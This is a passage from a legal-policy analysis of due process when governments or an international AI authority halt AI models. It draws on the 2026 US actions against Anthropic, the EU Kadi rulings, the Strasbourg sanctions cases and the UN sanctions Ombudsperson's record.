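Anthropic got poor notice. Even if officials had called first, a company would not learn from a warning about a security flaw that it was about to lose the right to serve its customers. Anthropic also had no published standard to meet. On 2 June President Trump had given several departments 60 days to develop a classified test to decide which models need special treatment, and the order against Anthropic came ten days later. The Cato Institute criticised the order for the lack of a published standard, and also argued that if advanced hacking ability was the problem, Commerce should have sent similar letters to other developers.

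The government gave almost no written reasons. Its letter was private, so the usual excuse that publishing reasons would help attackers doesn't apply. Intelligence about a suspected Chinese group would be harder to share, although the Defense Department had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. A written explanation the next morning would not have reduced safety either, because both models were already off.

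Anthropic had no formal hearing before or after the order. The meetings from 15 June were a partial substitute, since the officials there could influence the outcome and the order eventually changed. But Anthropic was negotiating with the department that had issued the order, with no neutral person present.

Export regulations allow a company to appeal an administrative action to the under secretary. Here that would have meant asking Kessler to overrule his boss, who had signed the letter. The remedy was the withdrawal, and neither Anthropic nor its customers appear to have received compensation for the lost days.

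### Why no court ruled on it

A court could have decided whether access to a model is an export and whether the two provisions covered this order. It could also have heard constitutional claims, including a claim that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. But the 2018 Act's exemption also removes the ordinary route for asking a judge to strike down an agency decision as arbitrary, so a company usually has to show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company made that argument against Commerce's restrictions on exports to it, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused it an injunction. Under that test, a judge might have upheld the order even if the government's technical assessment was wrong.

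Anthropic appears to have preferred talks to a lawsuit, but one of its customers, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The controls ended a week later, and the suit does not appear to have produced a ruling. Courts generally won't decide a dispute over an order that no longer exists, unless the dispute is likely to recur but would always end too soon to litigate. To argue for that exception, Legion could have cited Kessler's remark that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal".

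### The order that did reach the courts

Anthropic had already fought the government over a different sanction that year. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of defence contracts. He formally designated it on 3 March under two statutes. The statutes have different procedures for judicial review (Mayer Brown, 2026), so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

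| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld by two judges to one, 25 September |
| Missing procedure | Government conceded errors; court found them harmful | Court found the error harmless |
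| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; request for rehearing pending |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gave Anthropic a nearly complete win. The government's only rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Government lawyers had conceded that Anthropic has no access to its models once the military installs them, although such access was the main danger the government had alleged. The court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found a due process violation, because the risk of error was serious and nothing was urgent enough to justify acting before Anthropic could respond. These two reasons resemble the second and third factors in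 *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed on similar facts. The majority held that § 4713 covers a supplier whose product might limit military operations, even if the supplier means no harm, and that the designation was a response to a refused contract term, not to Anthropic's speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute as requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also treated as harmless the department's failure to follow mandatory procedures before the designation.

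According to Anthropic's petition for rehearing, the majority reasoned that such process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That is plausible, since the two sides had argued over the contract for months and neither would move. But a reply from Anthropic could have corrected the claim about access to installed models before the ban instead of months after it. If judges excuse a missing hearing because the official had already made up his mind, the right to a hearing gives the least protection to those who need it most, the people whose cases have been prejudged. Notice was also slow after the decision. Hegseth's written determination was dated 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received the document on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

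On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

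### What carries over to an international authority

The California court issued its first injunction 17 days after the suit was filed, which is fast for litigation on this scale. If Anthropic had sued over the export order on 13 June and the court had moved as quickly, the injunction would have come on 30 June, the day the controls ended. An international tribunal would probably be slower, so if an authority's temporary orders last a few weeks, appeals will mainly provide remedies after the orders end, such as compensation or a corrected rule for the next case.

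The June order restricted foreigners' access, but Americans lost access too because the company had no way to separate the two groups. An authority that bars a model in some countries or for some users could cause the same problem. It could easily find out beforehand by asking the developer what compliance would involve.

The comparison with an international authority has limits. Commerce had criminal penalties and a developer within US borders, whereas the authority would depend on a state to carry out its orders. Anthropic could get meetings with senior officials within days, which a developer in a small country might not manage with a distant international body. It could also have gone to court, though it chose not to in June. Anthropic's history of conflict with the administration makes the motive for the order harder to judge, and a body of many governments would bring different rivalries.

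The episode can't show whether a fairer procedure would have made anyone less safe. That depends on how dangerous the weakness was, and the government still holds the evidence.

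## What did the Kadi rulings demand of UN sanctions?

In Anthropic's disputes with the US government, the officials who made each order also had to defend it. A state implementing an international body's order can instead argue that someone else made the decision and it had to obey. European governments made this argument for more than a decade against Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the European Union froze because the UN Security Council had put him on a sanctions list. The rulings in his case are the best available guide to how a court might treat an AI authority's stop order.

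### From the UN list to a frozen bank account

In October 1999, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the Security Council ordered every state to freeze the funds of the Taliban, who were sheltering al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. It set up a committee of all its members to run the sanctions. In December 2000 it extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates and told the committee to keep a list of them.

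A government proposes a name for the list and the committee must agree by consensus, so any one member can block a listing. For years, any one member could also block a removal. The committee listed Kadi before a 2006 resolution required the proposing government to submit a "statement of case" with as much detail as possible, and before a 2008 resolution required the committee to publish a summary of its reasons.

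The committee cannot give orders to a bank, but Article 25 of the UN Charter requires member states to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, that duty prevails over their duties under any other international agreement, so a government cannot refuse to freeze an account by citing a human rights treaty. The recognised exception is *jus cogens*, the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the ban on torture.

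EU members carry out these freezes through an EU regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state. The regulation lists the names in an annex, which the European Commission amends when the UN committee changes its list. A bank in Frankfurt that blocks an account is therefore obeying European law, and Kadi's case depended on this.

### The first case: may a European court look at all?

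The US Treasury designated Kadi a terrorist on 12 October 2001. At the United States' request, the UN committee listed him on 17 October, and the Commission added him to the EU annex two days later. Neither the EU's Council, where the member governments sit, nor the Commission told him what evidence there was against him. He sued in December.

The Court of First Instance, the lower EU court (now called the General Court), dismissed Kadi's case in September 2005. It reasoned that the Security Council had left the EU no discretion, so reviewing the regulation would mean indirectly reviewing the Security Council. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the lower court would test UN measures only against *jus cogens* and would not check whether the committee had its facts right or whether the freeze was proportionate. It recognised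 that this left a gap in Kadi's judicial protection, but held that *jus cogens* allowed it.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned this ruling on 3 September 2008. Its judgment, reprinted in NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008), treats the EU's treaties as its constitution and holds that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights, even one that carries out an international obligation. The Court would review only the EU regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, and annulling the regulation would not change the resolution's rank in international law. The Court also found that the UN Charter lets each UN member choose how to implement the Security Council's decisions in its own legal system.

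The EU's Council had given Kadi no evidence. It gave the judges none either, because it maintained that they had no power to examine any. The Court held that the EU had violated his rights of defence, his right to an effective legal remedy and his right to property. It annulled the regulation as it applied to him and to Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden that had also sued.

Under the ruling, the EU need not warn or hear someone before freezing their assets for the first time, because advance notice would let them move the money. But it must give its reasons with the decision or as soon as possible afterwards, so that the person can decide whether to sue and a court can review the decision. Security concerns may justify withholding some information, but the freeze is still subject to review.

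The Court also kept the freeze on Kadi and Al Barakaat in force for up to three months, because they might otherwise have moved their funds before the EU could correct its procedure. It had found only the procedure unlawful, and it noted that the freeze itself might still prove justified.

### The second case: how good must the reasons be?

The EU used the three months to list Kadi again. On 21 October 2008 the UN committee released its summary of reasons. The Commission sent it to him the next day and gave him until 10 November to reply. He disputed every allegation, asked to see the evidence, and submitted documents to show that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had dropped their criminal investigations of him. On 28 November the Commission relisted him and backdated the listing to May 2002. The new regulation entered into force on 3 December, exactly three months after the ruling.

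Kadi sued again and won in the General Court in 2010. The court found that the Commission had respected his rights only in a "purely formal and superficial sense", because the Commission considered itself bound by the UN committee's findings and made no real effort to refute his evidence. The Commission, the EU's Council and the United Kingdom appealed, and thirteen other member states supported them.

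The Court of Justice rejected the appeals on 18 July 2013. It held that the EU must give a listed person at least the UN committee's summary of reasons, let the person respond, and examine the response carefully and impartially. Before deciding to keep someone on its list, the EU must provide the reasons and a chance to reply, since the sanctions no longer depend on surprise.

If a listed person sues, the EU has to show that its reasons are well founded, and the person doesn't have to disprove them. Judges can ask the EU for evidence, including confidential evidence that they may withhold from the person. If the EU can't produce any, the judges decide on the material they have. They uphold the listing if at least one reason is specific, supported by evidence and serious enough to justify the freeze by itself.

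In what the Court calls "in principle the full review" of lawfulness, judges can check the facts behind a listing and annul it if it rests on a mistake, even an honest one. They cannot replace the EU's decision with their own.

None of the UN committee's five allegations passed.

| Allegation | Specific enough? | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kadi founded and directed the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity that joined al-Qaeda | Yes | The EU produced no evidence of the charity's links to terrorism |
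| In 1992 he hired a man with ties to bin Laden to run its European offices | Yes | It might have justified a listing in 2002, but was too old to justify one in 2008 without further support |
| In 1995 a militant leader said that the charity had supported fighters in Bosnia | Yes | The EU produced nothing to show that the statement was accurate |
| Plotters may have planned an attack at a Sarajevo bank in which he held shares | Yes | The EU produced no evidence |
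| His firms in Albania funnelled money to extremists | No | The summary gave no firms, dates or names of extremists |

These results do not prove that the allegations were false, because neither the Commission nor the judges ever saw the evidence behind the American request. The Commission had only the UN committee's summary. The General Court had treated the failure to disclose that evidence as a violation of Kadi's rights. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the EU could not be at fault for failing to share what it did not have, but that it also could not rely on allegations it was unable to support. An EU court cannot order the UN to release evidence, but under this rule, a UN committee that keeps its evidence secret risks having its sanctions go unenforced in Europe.

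By then the dispute was no longer urgent, because the UN committee had removed Kadi from its list on 5 October 2012 (United Nations, *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi*, 2012). It did so after a review by its Ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests for removal. AP's *UN removes Saudi businessman from blacklist* (2012) reported that the Ombudsperson had recommended removing him. The European Commission (2012) removed him from the EU annex six days later.

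Kadi won in court in 2008 and 2010, but neither judgment released his money. The first left the freeze in place until the Commission renewed it, and the second could not take effect while it was under appeal. His assets stayed frozen for almost eleven years. The rulings may have helped him indirectly by increasing the pressure on the UN to improve its procedures. They were not the only cause of the improvements, since in June 2008, two months before the first judgment, the Security Council had already ordered the committee to publish its reasons.

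### Article 103 and the other objections

In the second case, the EU's Council asked the Court of Justice to abandon the 2008 ruling. The Council argued that the ruling disregarded the primacy of the UN Charter and put states that belong to both the UN and the EU in an impossible position.

The Court's reply is only partly convincing. An EU judgment does not alter the rank of a Security Council resolution in international law, but this means the resolution still binds the member states. The EU treaties are international agreements, so under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the states' Charter duties prevail over them. If the EU had released Kadi's money while he was still on the UN list, its members would have broken the Charter, and an EU judgment would not have excused them. The three-month delay and the pending appeal prevented this.

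Another objection is that one court's refusal to apply UN sanctions encourages others to refuse. Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Court, warned in 2007 that the sanctions could not apply uniformly if national courts could disregard them to protect individuals' rights. Any court that regards its own constitution as supreme could use the Court of Justice's reasoning, including courts that do their government's bidding. A government that wanted to protect a friend of the regime could have such a court rule that the sanctions were unconstitutional.

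The best reply is that the Court set a condition the UN could meet. It accepted the Security Council's authority to decide what threatens international peace and allowed asset freezes without warning, but it required reasons and some proof. A court that refused to enforce a measure even after seeing good evidence could not rely on *Kadi*. Courts could still abuse the ruling, but the abuse would be easier to recognise.

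The Council also complained that the EU was taking over the role of the competent international bodies. Governments from every region can sit on the Security Council, while the EU's judges all come from its own member states. But the UN had no court where Kadi could have brought his case instead. The main question is what European judges should do if the UN or another international body creates such a court.

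### Equivalent protection

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU institution, applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Switzerland. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), Ireland had impounded an aircraft that a Turkish airline had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. Ireland did so under an EU regulation that implemented UN sanctions. The court held that when a state merely carries out its obligations to an organisation, the court presumes that the state complies with the Convention if the organisation's protection of fundamental rights is at least equivalent to the Convention's. The applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection was manifestly deficient in the particular case. The court found that the EU met the standard of equivalent protection, largely because the EU has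 its own courts.

In his first case, Kadi argued that EU courts had to review the freeze on his assets so long as the UN offered no adequate protection. The Commission replied that the courts should not interfere so long as a listed person had an acceptable opportunity to be heard within the UN. The Court of Justice found that the UN procedure fell far short of this. The sanctions committee's process was still essentially diplomatic, applicants had no right to argue their case or see any reasons, and any committee member could veto a removal from the list.

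In 2013, when the Ombudsperson was already at work, the Court again found that the UN did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The Court has never promised to defer to the UN if it sets up a real tribunal. Its reasoning suggests that a tribunal would influence its rulings, but it has also called review of EU measures a constitutional guarantee, so it might keep at least some review even then.

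### Nada and Al-Dulimi: two cases against Switzerland

The Strasbourg court dealt with UN sanctions directly in two Swiss cases, in which the Swiss courts had deferred almost entirely to the Security Council.

Youssef Nada, an Italian and Egyptian businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres inside Switzerland. The UN committee listed him in November 2001. Switzerland implemented the UN travel ban, and from late 2003 he could not cross Swiss territory, his only way out by land. The European Court of Human Rights' *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) recounts that immigration officials refused to let him enter for medical treatment and to see his lawyers. In 2005 a Swiss prosecutor closed the investigation against him because the accusations were unsubstantiated, but the government said it could not take him off its list while he was on the UN's. The UN would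 not tell him which country had proposed listing him.

The Swiss Federal Court rejected Youssef Nada's appeal in 2007, relying on Article 103 of the UN Charter and holding that the right to a fair trial was not part of *jus cogens*. In September 2012, three years after the UN committee delisted him, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated his rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy. All 17 judges agreed, according to The Local's *Bern violated Youssef Nada's rights* (2012).

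In Nada v. Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights found that the resolution had left Switzerland some latitude, "limited but nevertheless real", and that Switzerland should have tried to adapt the sanctions to Nada's situation. The court reached this result without saying that the Convention outranks the UN Charter. This was a sensible way to avoid the conflict, since the resolution allowed exceptions for court proceedings.

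The second case allowed less flexibility. According to the Security Council, Khalaf Al-Dulimi was the head of finance of Saddam Hussein's secret services. After the 2003 war, the Council ordered states to freeze the assets of senior officials of the former regime and transfer them to a development fund for Iraq. In 2006 Switzerland ordered the confiscation of about 270 million Swiss francs from Al-Dulimi and a company he managed. The Federal Court checked only that they were on the UN list and that the assets belonged to them.

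In *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held by fifteen votes to two that the Swiss courts had violated the right of access to a court by refusing to review a confiscation made under a Security Council resolution. The Court presumed that the Security Council does not intend to make states violate human rights unless it says so clearly. The resolution did not explicitly prevent Swiss courts from reviewing the confiscation, so Switzerland's obligations did not conflict and the Court had no need to apply Article 103 of the UN Charter. It held that national judges must be able to obtain enough information, if necessary in confidence, to decide whether a listing is arbitrary. If they can't get it, that is a strong sign that the listing is arbitrary.

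The arbitrariness test in *Al-Dulimi* is less demanding than the test in *Kadi*, because a listing can be wrong without being arbitrary. It also applies to people who, like Al-Dulimi, have offered no specific argument against their listing. The court awarded him no money.

The Swiss government had raised the good practical objection that its judges could not remove Al-Dulimi from the UN list even if they found that he did not belong on it. The judgment implies that Switzerland would then have to refuse to confiscate the money, but it does not explain how Switzerland could do so without breaking its duty to the Security Council. The French government argued that equivalent protection was the wrong test for the UN, because it suits only organisations whose founding treaties have no clause giving them priority over other agreements. Because the court found no conflict of obligations, it did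 not decide whether the test was right or which treaty ranks higher.

### A stop order in the European Union

Suppose the data centre in the earlier example is in the EU, and the EU carries out the authority's stop order by adopting a regulation that names the developer. The order again rests on the computation count and the intelligence report that the model is dangerous.

The developer could challenge the regulation in the General Court because the regulation names it. The developer would not need its government's support or a right to appeal at the authority.

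A firm sanctioned by the AI authority would be in a better position under Article 103 than Kadi was. The article gives priority to duties under the UN Charter, and a treaty on AI would be an ordinary agreement without that priority. A clause in the treaty claiming priority over other agreements would not bind countries that had not joined. The firm would lose this advantage if the Security Council ordered states to comply with the authority's decisions, but any of the five permanent members could veto such an order.

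The developer would not automatically be entitled to a hearing before the first order. Under *Kadi*, the EU can act without notice where notice would defeat the measure, as when it freezes money that could otherwise be moved. A data centre is much harder to move than money, but a developer could copy the model's weights to another site before a hearing took place. The EU could therefore justify a surprise order to secure the weights more easily than a surprise halt over a disputed count of computation. In both cases, it would have to give the developer its reasons promptly and hear the developer before extending a temporary order.

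The General Court could check the order's computation count against power records and chip logs, many of which EU officials could collect themselves because the data centre is on EU territory. If the count was right, the court would probably uphold the order on that ground alone. Otherwise the order would depend on the intelligence claim that the model is dangerous. That claim would be specific enough if it identified the test, its date and the result, but the court would have to disregard it if the intelligence service refused to let even the judges see its evidence.

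The weakness of this protection is that it is slow. The General Court took nearly four years to decide Kadi's first case and 19 months to decide the second, while a developer's model might be obsolete within a year. The developer could ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime, but judges might hesitate to do so if the authority was warning of a catastrophe. Even if the developer won, the court could leave the halt in force for a few months, as the Court of Justice did with Kadi's asset freeze in 2008. Three months mattered little in a freeze that lasted eleven years, but the same delay could deprive a developer of most of the value of winning.

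Treaty drafters could bar national courts from reviewing stop orders. Such a clause would displace the presumption in *Al-Dulimi*, and the Strasbourg court would then have to rule on the conflict it has so far avoided. If the authority had an independent tribunal, the court might apply the *Bosphorus* presumption. The clause would not work in the EU, where review rests on the EU's own treaties. The Court of Justice can also give an opinion on an agreement before the EU joins it, and if the opinion is negative, the EU cannot join unless the agreement or the EU's treaties change.

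### Where courts decline to review

In a country whose courts followed the Swiss Federal Court's approach, a judge hearing the same developer's case would check only that the authority had issued the order and that it covered this data centre. An engineer's proof that the authority had counted the same computation twice would make no difference. Under the approach the EU's lower court took in 2005, the judge would also check for violations of *jus cogens*, but that would rarely help a company complaining of a miscount. The developer would then have to rely on whatever appeal the authority itself offered, or on its government being willing to intervene.

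The authority could enforce sanctions faster in such countries, and without sharing evidence, but its mistakes would last longer because no judge would find them. Developers, including those that intended to break the rules, might prefer to build in countries with demanding courts. The authority could reduce that incentive by giving every implementing state the evidence that an EU court would demand, whether or not local judges would ask for it.

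## How does the UN sanctions Ombudsperson work, and what has it achieved?

Where national courts won't examine the basis for a stop order, the developer depends on whatever review the authority itself provides. The UN has offered such a review since 2010 for one of its sanctions lists, which covers al-Qaeda, ISIL (Islamic State) and associated people and groups. Anyone on the list can ask the Ombudsperson, an independent official appointed by the Secretary-General, to examine whether they still belong there. Kadi was removed from the list after such a review.

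### How the office got its power

Listed people could first apply for removal without their government's help in late 2006, when the Security Council opened the Focal Point, a desk in the UN Secretariat. It did little more than pass their requests on to governments. The first *Kadi* judgment showed that European courts would not treat this as a fair hearing, and in December 2009 the Council created the Ombudsperson through Resolution 1904.

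Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was the first Ombudsperson. At first she could collect information, question the petitioner and set out the main arguments in a report, but she could not recommend an outcome, and any one of the sanctions committee's 15 members could block a removal from the list. Resolution 1989 changed both rules in June 2011. The Ombudsperson now recommends whether to remove the petitioner, and a recommendation to remove takes effect unless the whole committee rejects it or a member takes the matter to the Security Council.

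The Council has to renew the office's mandate every few years. Resolution 2734 of June 2024 extended it to 17 June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2024).

### A petition, stage by stage

Petitioners do not need a government's support or a lawyer. The first deadline starts to run when the Ombudsperson accepts the petition and sends it to the committee.

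The Ombudsperson has four months to gather information and may extend this by two. The office writes to the committee's members, the governments that proposed the listing, the governments of the petitioner's nationality and residence, and any others that might have relevant information. If the governments that proposed the listing don't object to removal, the Ombudsperson can shorten this stage.

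Governments don't always answer the Ombudsperson's requests for information. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, became Ombudsperson on 14 February 2022 (Malay Mail, 2022). *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (Malanjum, 2024) records 37 requests to governments in a little over six months and 21 replies that contained information. Eight states had nothing to share, and 18 had yet to respond in the cases then open.

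A two-month dialogue follows, which the Ombudsperson may also extend by two months. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner and tests the answers, usually in person in the country where the petitioner lives. Malanjum considered these interviews essential for judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind. In one case he could not meet the petitioner for security reasons, so he spoke to a relative and a lawyer instead.

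The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report, which analyses the information and recommends keeping or removing the name. The committee has 15 days to read it in the UN's six official languages before it goes on the agenda. The Ombudsperson presents the report in person. Governments that supplied information may attend and make statements, but the petitioner has no right to do so.

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list unless a committee member proposes removal and all the others agree. The petitioner can apply again, but only with additional information. If the Ombudsperson recommends delisting, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree within that time to keep them. If they disagree, any member can have the question sent to the Security Council, which has another 60 days to decide, and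 the sanctions continue until it does.

A government that opposes a recommended delisting therefore has to take the dispute to the Security Council. A permanent member has an advantage there because it could veto the delisting.

### The test the Ombudsperson applies

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. This standard is much lower than proof of a crime, and the office justifies it on the grounds that the sanctions are meant to be preventive. National court judgments do not bind the Ombudsperson, who looks instead at the information behind them.

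Because the test is whether a listing has a basis today, a man who left al-Qaeda ten years ago can come off the list even if the committee was right to list him. Someone who never had any connection with it can also come off, but will not get a ruling that the committee made a mistake. In *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, Malanjum (2024) explained that he made no assumptions about what the committee had seen at the time, so his analysis "does not constitute a review of the initial decision". He also pointed out that the committee hears nothing from people before it lists them. Once a petitioner has answered the allegations, he expected governments to provide more than the published summary of reasons, or at least to explain why that summary still justified the listing.

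### The record

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions (Malanjum, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente*). The committee had decided 105 of them after the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. The successful petitions removed 67 people and 28 entities from the list, plus one entity that was already on it under another name. Four more people came off the list before the Ombudsperson had finished their cases.

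A success rate of 69 per cent is high for any appeal and suggests that the list contained many names that governments could not or would not defend. But the rate has fallen. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Letter dated 8 February 2021 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (2021) records that the committee had granted 62 of 84 petitions, or 74 per cent, by that month. The committee granted only ten of the next 21.

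The five cases that the committee decided between July 2024 and March 2025 took between 12 and 14 months each:

| Case | Months from start to report | Days from report to presentation | Days from presentation to decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 10 | 101 | 0 | Refused |
| 107 (Yassine Chekkouri) | 10 | 59 | 63 | Delisted |
| 108 | 10 | 79 | 0 | Refused |
| 109 (Lionel Dumont) | 10 | 56 | 60 | Delisted |
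| 111 | 10 | 85 | 0 | Refused |

In every case the Ombudsperson used the full ten months that the rules allow with both extensions. The committee refused petitions on the day it heard the report, but the two successful petitioners waited about 60 more days, apparently because the committee let the period run out instead of agreeing to remove them at once. Formal notice, with a copy of the report, then took another two to four weeks.

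There is no public record of the committee overturning a recommendation to delist, or of a member sending one to the Security Council. This is the strongest evidence that the 2011 rule works, but it is limited because the reports are secret and outsiders cannot compare each recommendation with the result. They have to rely on successive Ombudspersons, who have freely criticised other things, to say whether governments overruled them.

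### Why have new petitions nearly stopped?

According to Kipfer Fasciati (2018), the office had accepted 81 petitions by August 2018, or about ten a year. It accepted 31 in the following six and a half years, and only one in the 12 months to March 2025.

Malanjum attributes the fall to many listed people not knowing the office exists, particularly in South-East Asia, where he held talks and looked for lawyers who would work for free. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain a fall, since the office was even less well known when it was new.

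A better explanation is that people with good cases applied first, which fits the falling success rate. Some of the names left on the list belong to people who will never apply. In May 2026 the committee removed seven entries, including that of a man reportedly killed by a drone strike in October 2012, seven months after it had listed him, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026). Few petitions could therefore mean either that the list has fewer mistakes or that it has many names nobody is checking.

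### Secret reports and insecure contracts

Outsiders never see the comprehensive reports. Petitioners used to get only a summary, but since Resolution 2734 they receive the report itself with security-sensitive passages removed, whether they win or lose. Malanjum called the reasons for a recommendation indispensable to due process. He also suggested publishing edited reports when a petitioner wins, but acknowledged that governments might then share less information.

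The published summaries of reasons can also be badly out of date. In February 2026 the committee removed Al-Nusrah Front, the Syrian armed group that became Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, whose leader was by then Syria's president. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* does not mention a petition, and it reproduces the group's entry, which still described it as aligned with al-Qaeda and carrying out terrorist operations. Governments can evidently remove a name for political reasons without changing the stated grounds, while an ordinary petitioner has to overcome those grounds with evidence.

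The office also lacks a court's powers to order governments to produce documents, annul a listing or award compensation. In a 2012 assessment, Ben Emmerson, then the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, thought the office had made the system fairer but still fell short of independent review, because the committee made the final decision. He recommended making the reviewer's decisions final.

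The Ombudsperson's independence depends on informal arrangements. The Ombudsperson is a consultant on a series of contracts, and the staff belong to the Secretariat's political department. Malanjum told the committee in November 2023 that he had no managerial authority over those staff and no UN travel document (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2023). Several states don't recognise UN immunity without that document, which is a serious problem for someone who travels to interview terrorism suspects. The Secretariat has promised to keep the staff's work separate, but Malanjum noted that this promise depends on the goodwill of its current officials.

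Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge, resigned in 2021 after complaining that these arrangements didn't protect the office's independence. Malanjum resigned in March 2025, effective that October, 16 months before his term was due to end. He gave no reason in his report of that month, but wrote that his position had become less certain because his contract depended on budget approval. The UN's cash shortage had also forced him to cancel an interview with a petitioner and delay the case by two months. The petitioner agreed to the delay, and the interview took place once the money arrived.

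A vacancy or a deadlocked committee can stall cases too. The Ombudsperson's post was empty for most of the year after August 2017. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that in August 2026 the Council still had not agreed on that year's committee chairs, mainly because of a dispute over Iran sanctions. The al-Qaeda and ISIL committee removed names anyway. But the 60 days start only when the committee finishes considering a report, so the default rule doesn't protect a petitioner if the committee never finishes.

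### What the office does better than a court

The Ombudsperson has a better chance than the *Kadi* judges had of seeing the evidence behind a listing, because 22 standing agreements or arrangements and one ad hoc arrangement provide for access to classified information. Some governments will discuss intelligence only face to face, which an official can accommodate more easily than a court. Governments still choose what to show, and in some cases the country that proposed the listing has sent only its opinion. But a government that withholds its evidence now risks losing the listing, since the Ombudsperson bases decisions on the information gathered during the review.

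The procedure is also quicker than the courts were for Kadi, and after a delisting no UN member has to keep the person's assets frozen. A European court can lift only a European freeze. For people who mainly want to get their money back and travel again, the Ombudsperson's procedure is probably more useful than a court judgment.

### The Focal Point

The Ombudsperson serves people on only one sanctions list. People on the others, such as those for North Korea, Libya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have to use the Focal Point. The Taliban also have to use it. The Council moved them to a separate list in 2011, on the same day that it strengthened the Ombudsperson.

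Under its original procedure, the Focal Point sent a delisting request to the government that had proposed the listing and to the governments of the person's nationality and residence. The request failed if no committee member then took it up. People therefore stayed on these lists if the committee did nothing, whereas the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone from the al-Qaeda and ISIL list takes effect if the committee does nothing.

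Resolution 2744 of July 2024 improved the early stages of the removal process by letting the Focal Point deal directly with petitioners and collect information for the committee. But the Focal Point cannot make recommendations that take effect by default, which is the Ombudsperson's most important power, so one unwilling government can still prevent a removal.

Governments defend the difference because sanctions on a warlord or a minister are often a bargaining tool in peace talks, and the Council wants to choose when to lift them. That reason is weak for a mid-level official or a shipping company, and an asset freeze hurts them just as much as it hurts someone on the al-Qaeda list.

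### What a developer could use

Direct access would help a developer immediately, because under the treaty drafts only states can complain. An AI authority could also copy the arrangements for classified information. Malanjum urged governments to sign these before a case arises, since the deadlines leave little time to negotiate afterwards. An authority could go further by requiring members to sign them. Its reviewer could then examine the intelligence report on the dangerous model and give the firm an edited version of the findings.

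The default rule would also be valuable. If a stop order ended on the reviewer's recommendation unless every member of the authority's council voted to keep it, a developer in Toronto would no longer be worse off than American and Chinese firms, whose governments hold vetoes under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The authority would still need a version of the referral to the Security Council, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, whereas the UN can relist a person it wrongly delisted.

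The process would have to be much faster. Thirteen months is tolerable when sanctions last ten years, but far too long for a halted training run. Much of that time is spent waiting for governments to reply, translating documents and travelling. A dispute over a computation count would need little of this because the records come from one data centre, so a reviewer with the right engineers could settle it in days. The intelligence claim would take longer because the reviewer would depend on a foreign service for the evidence.

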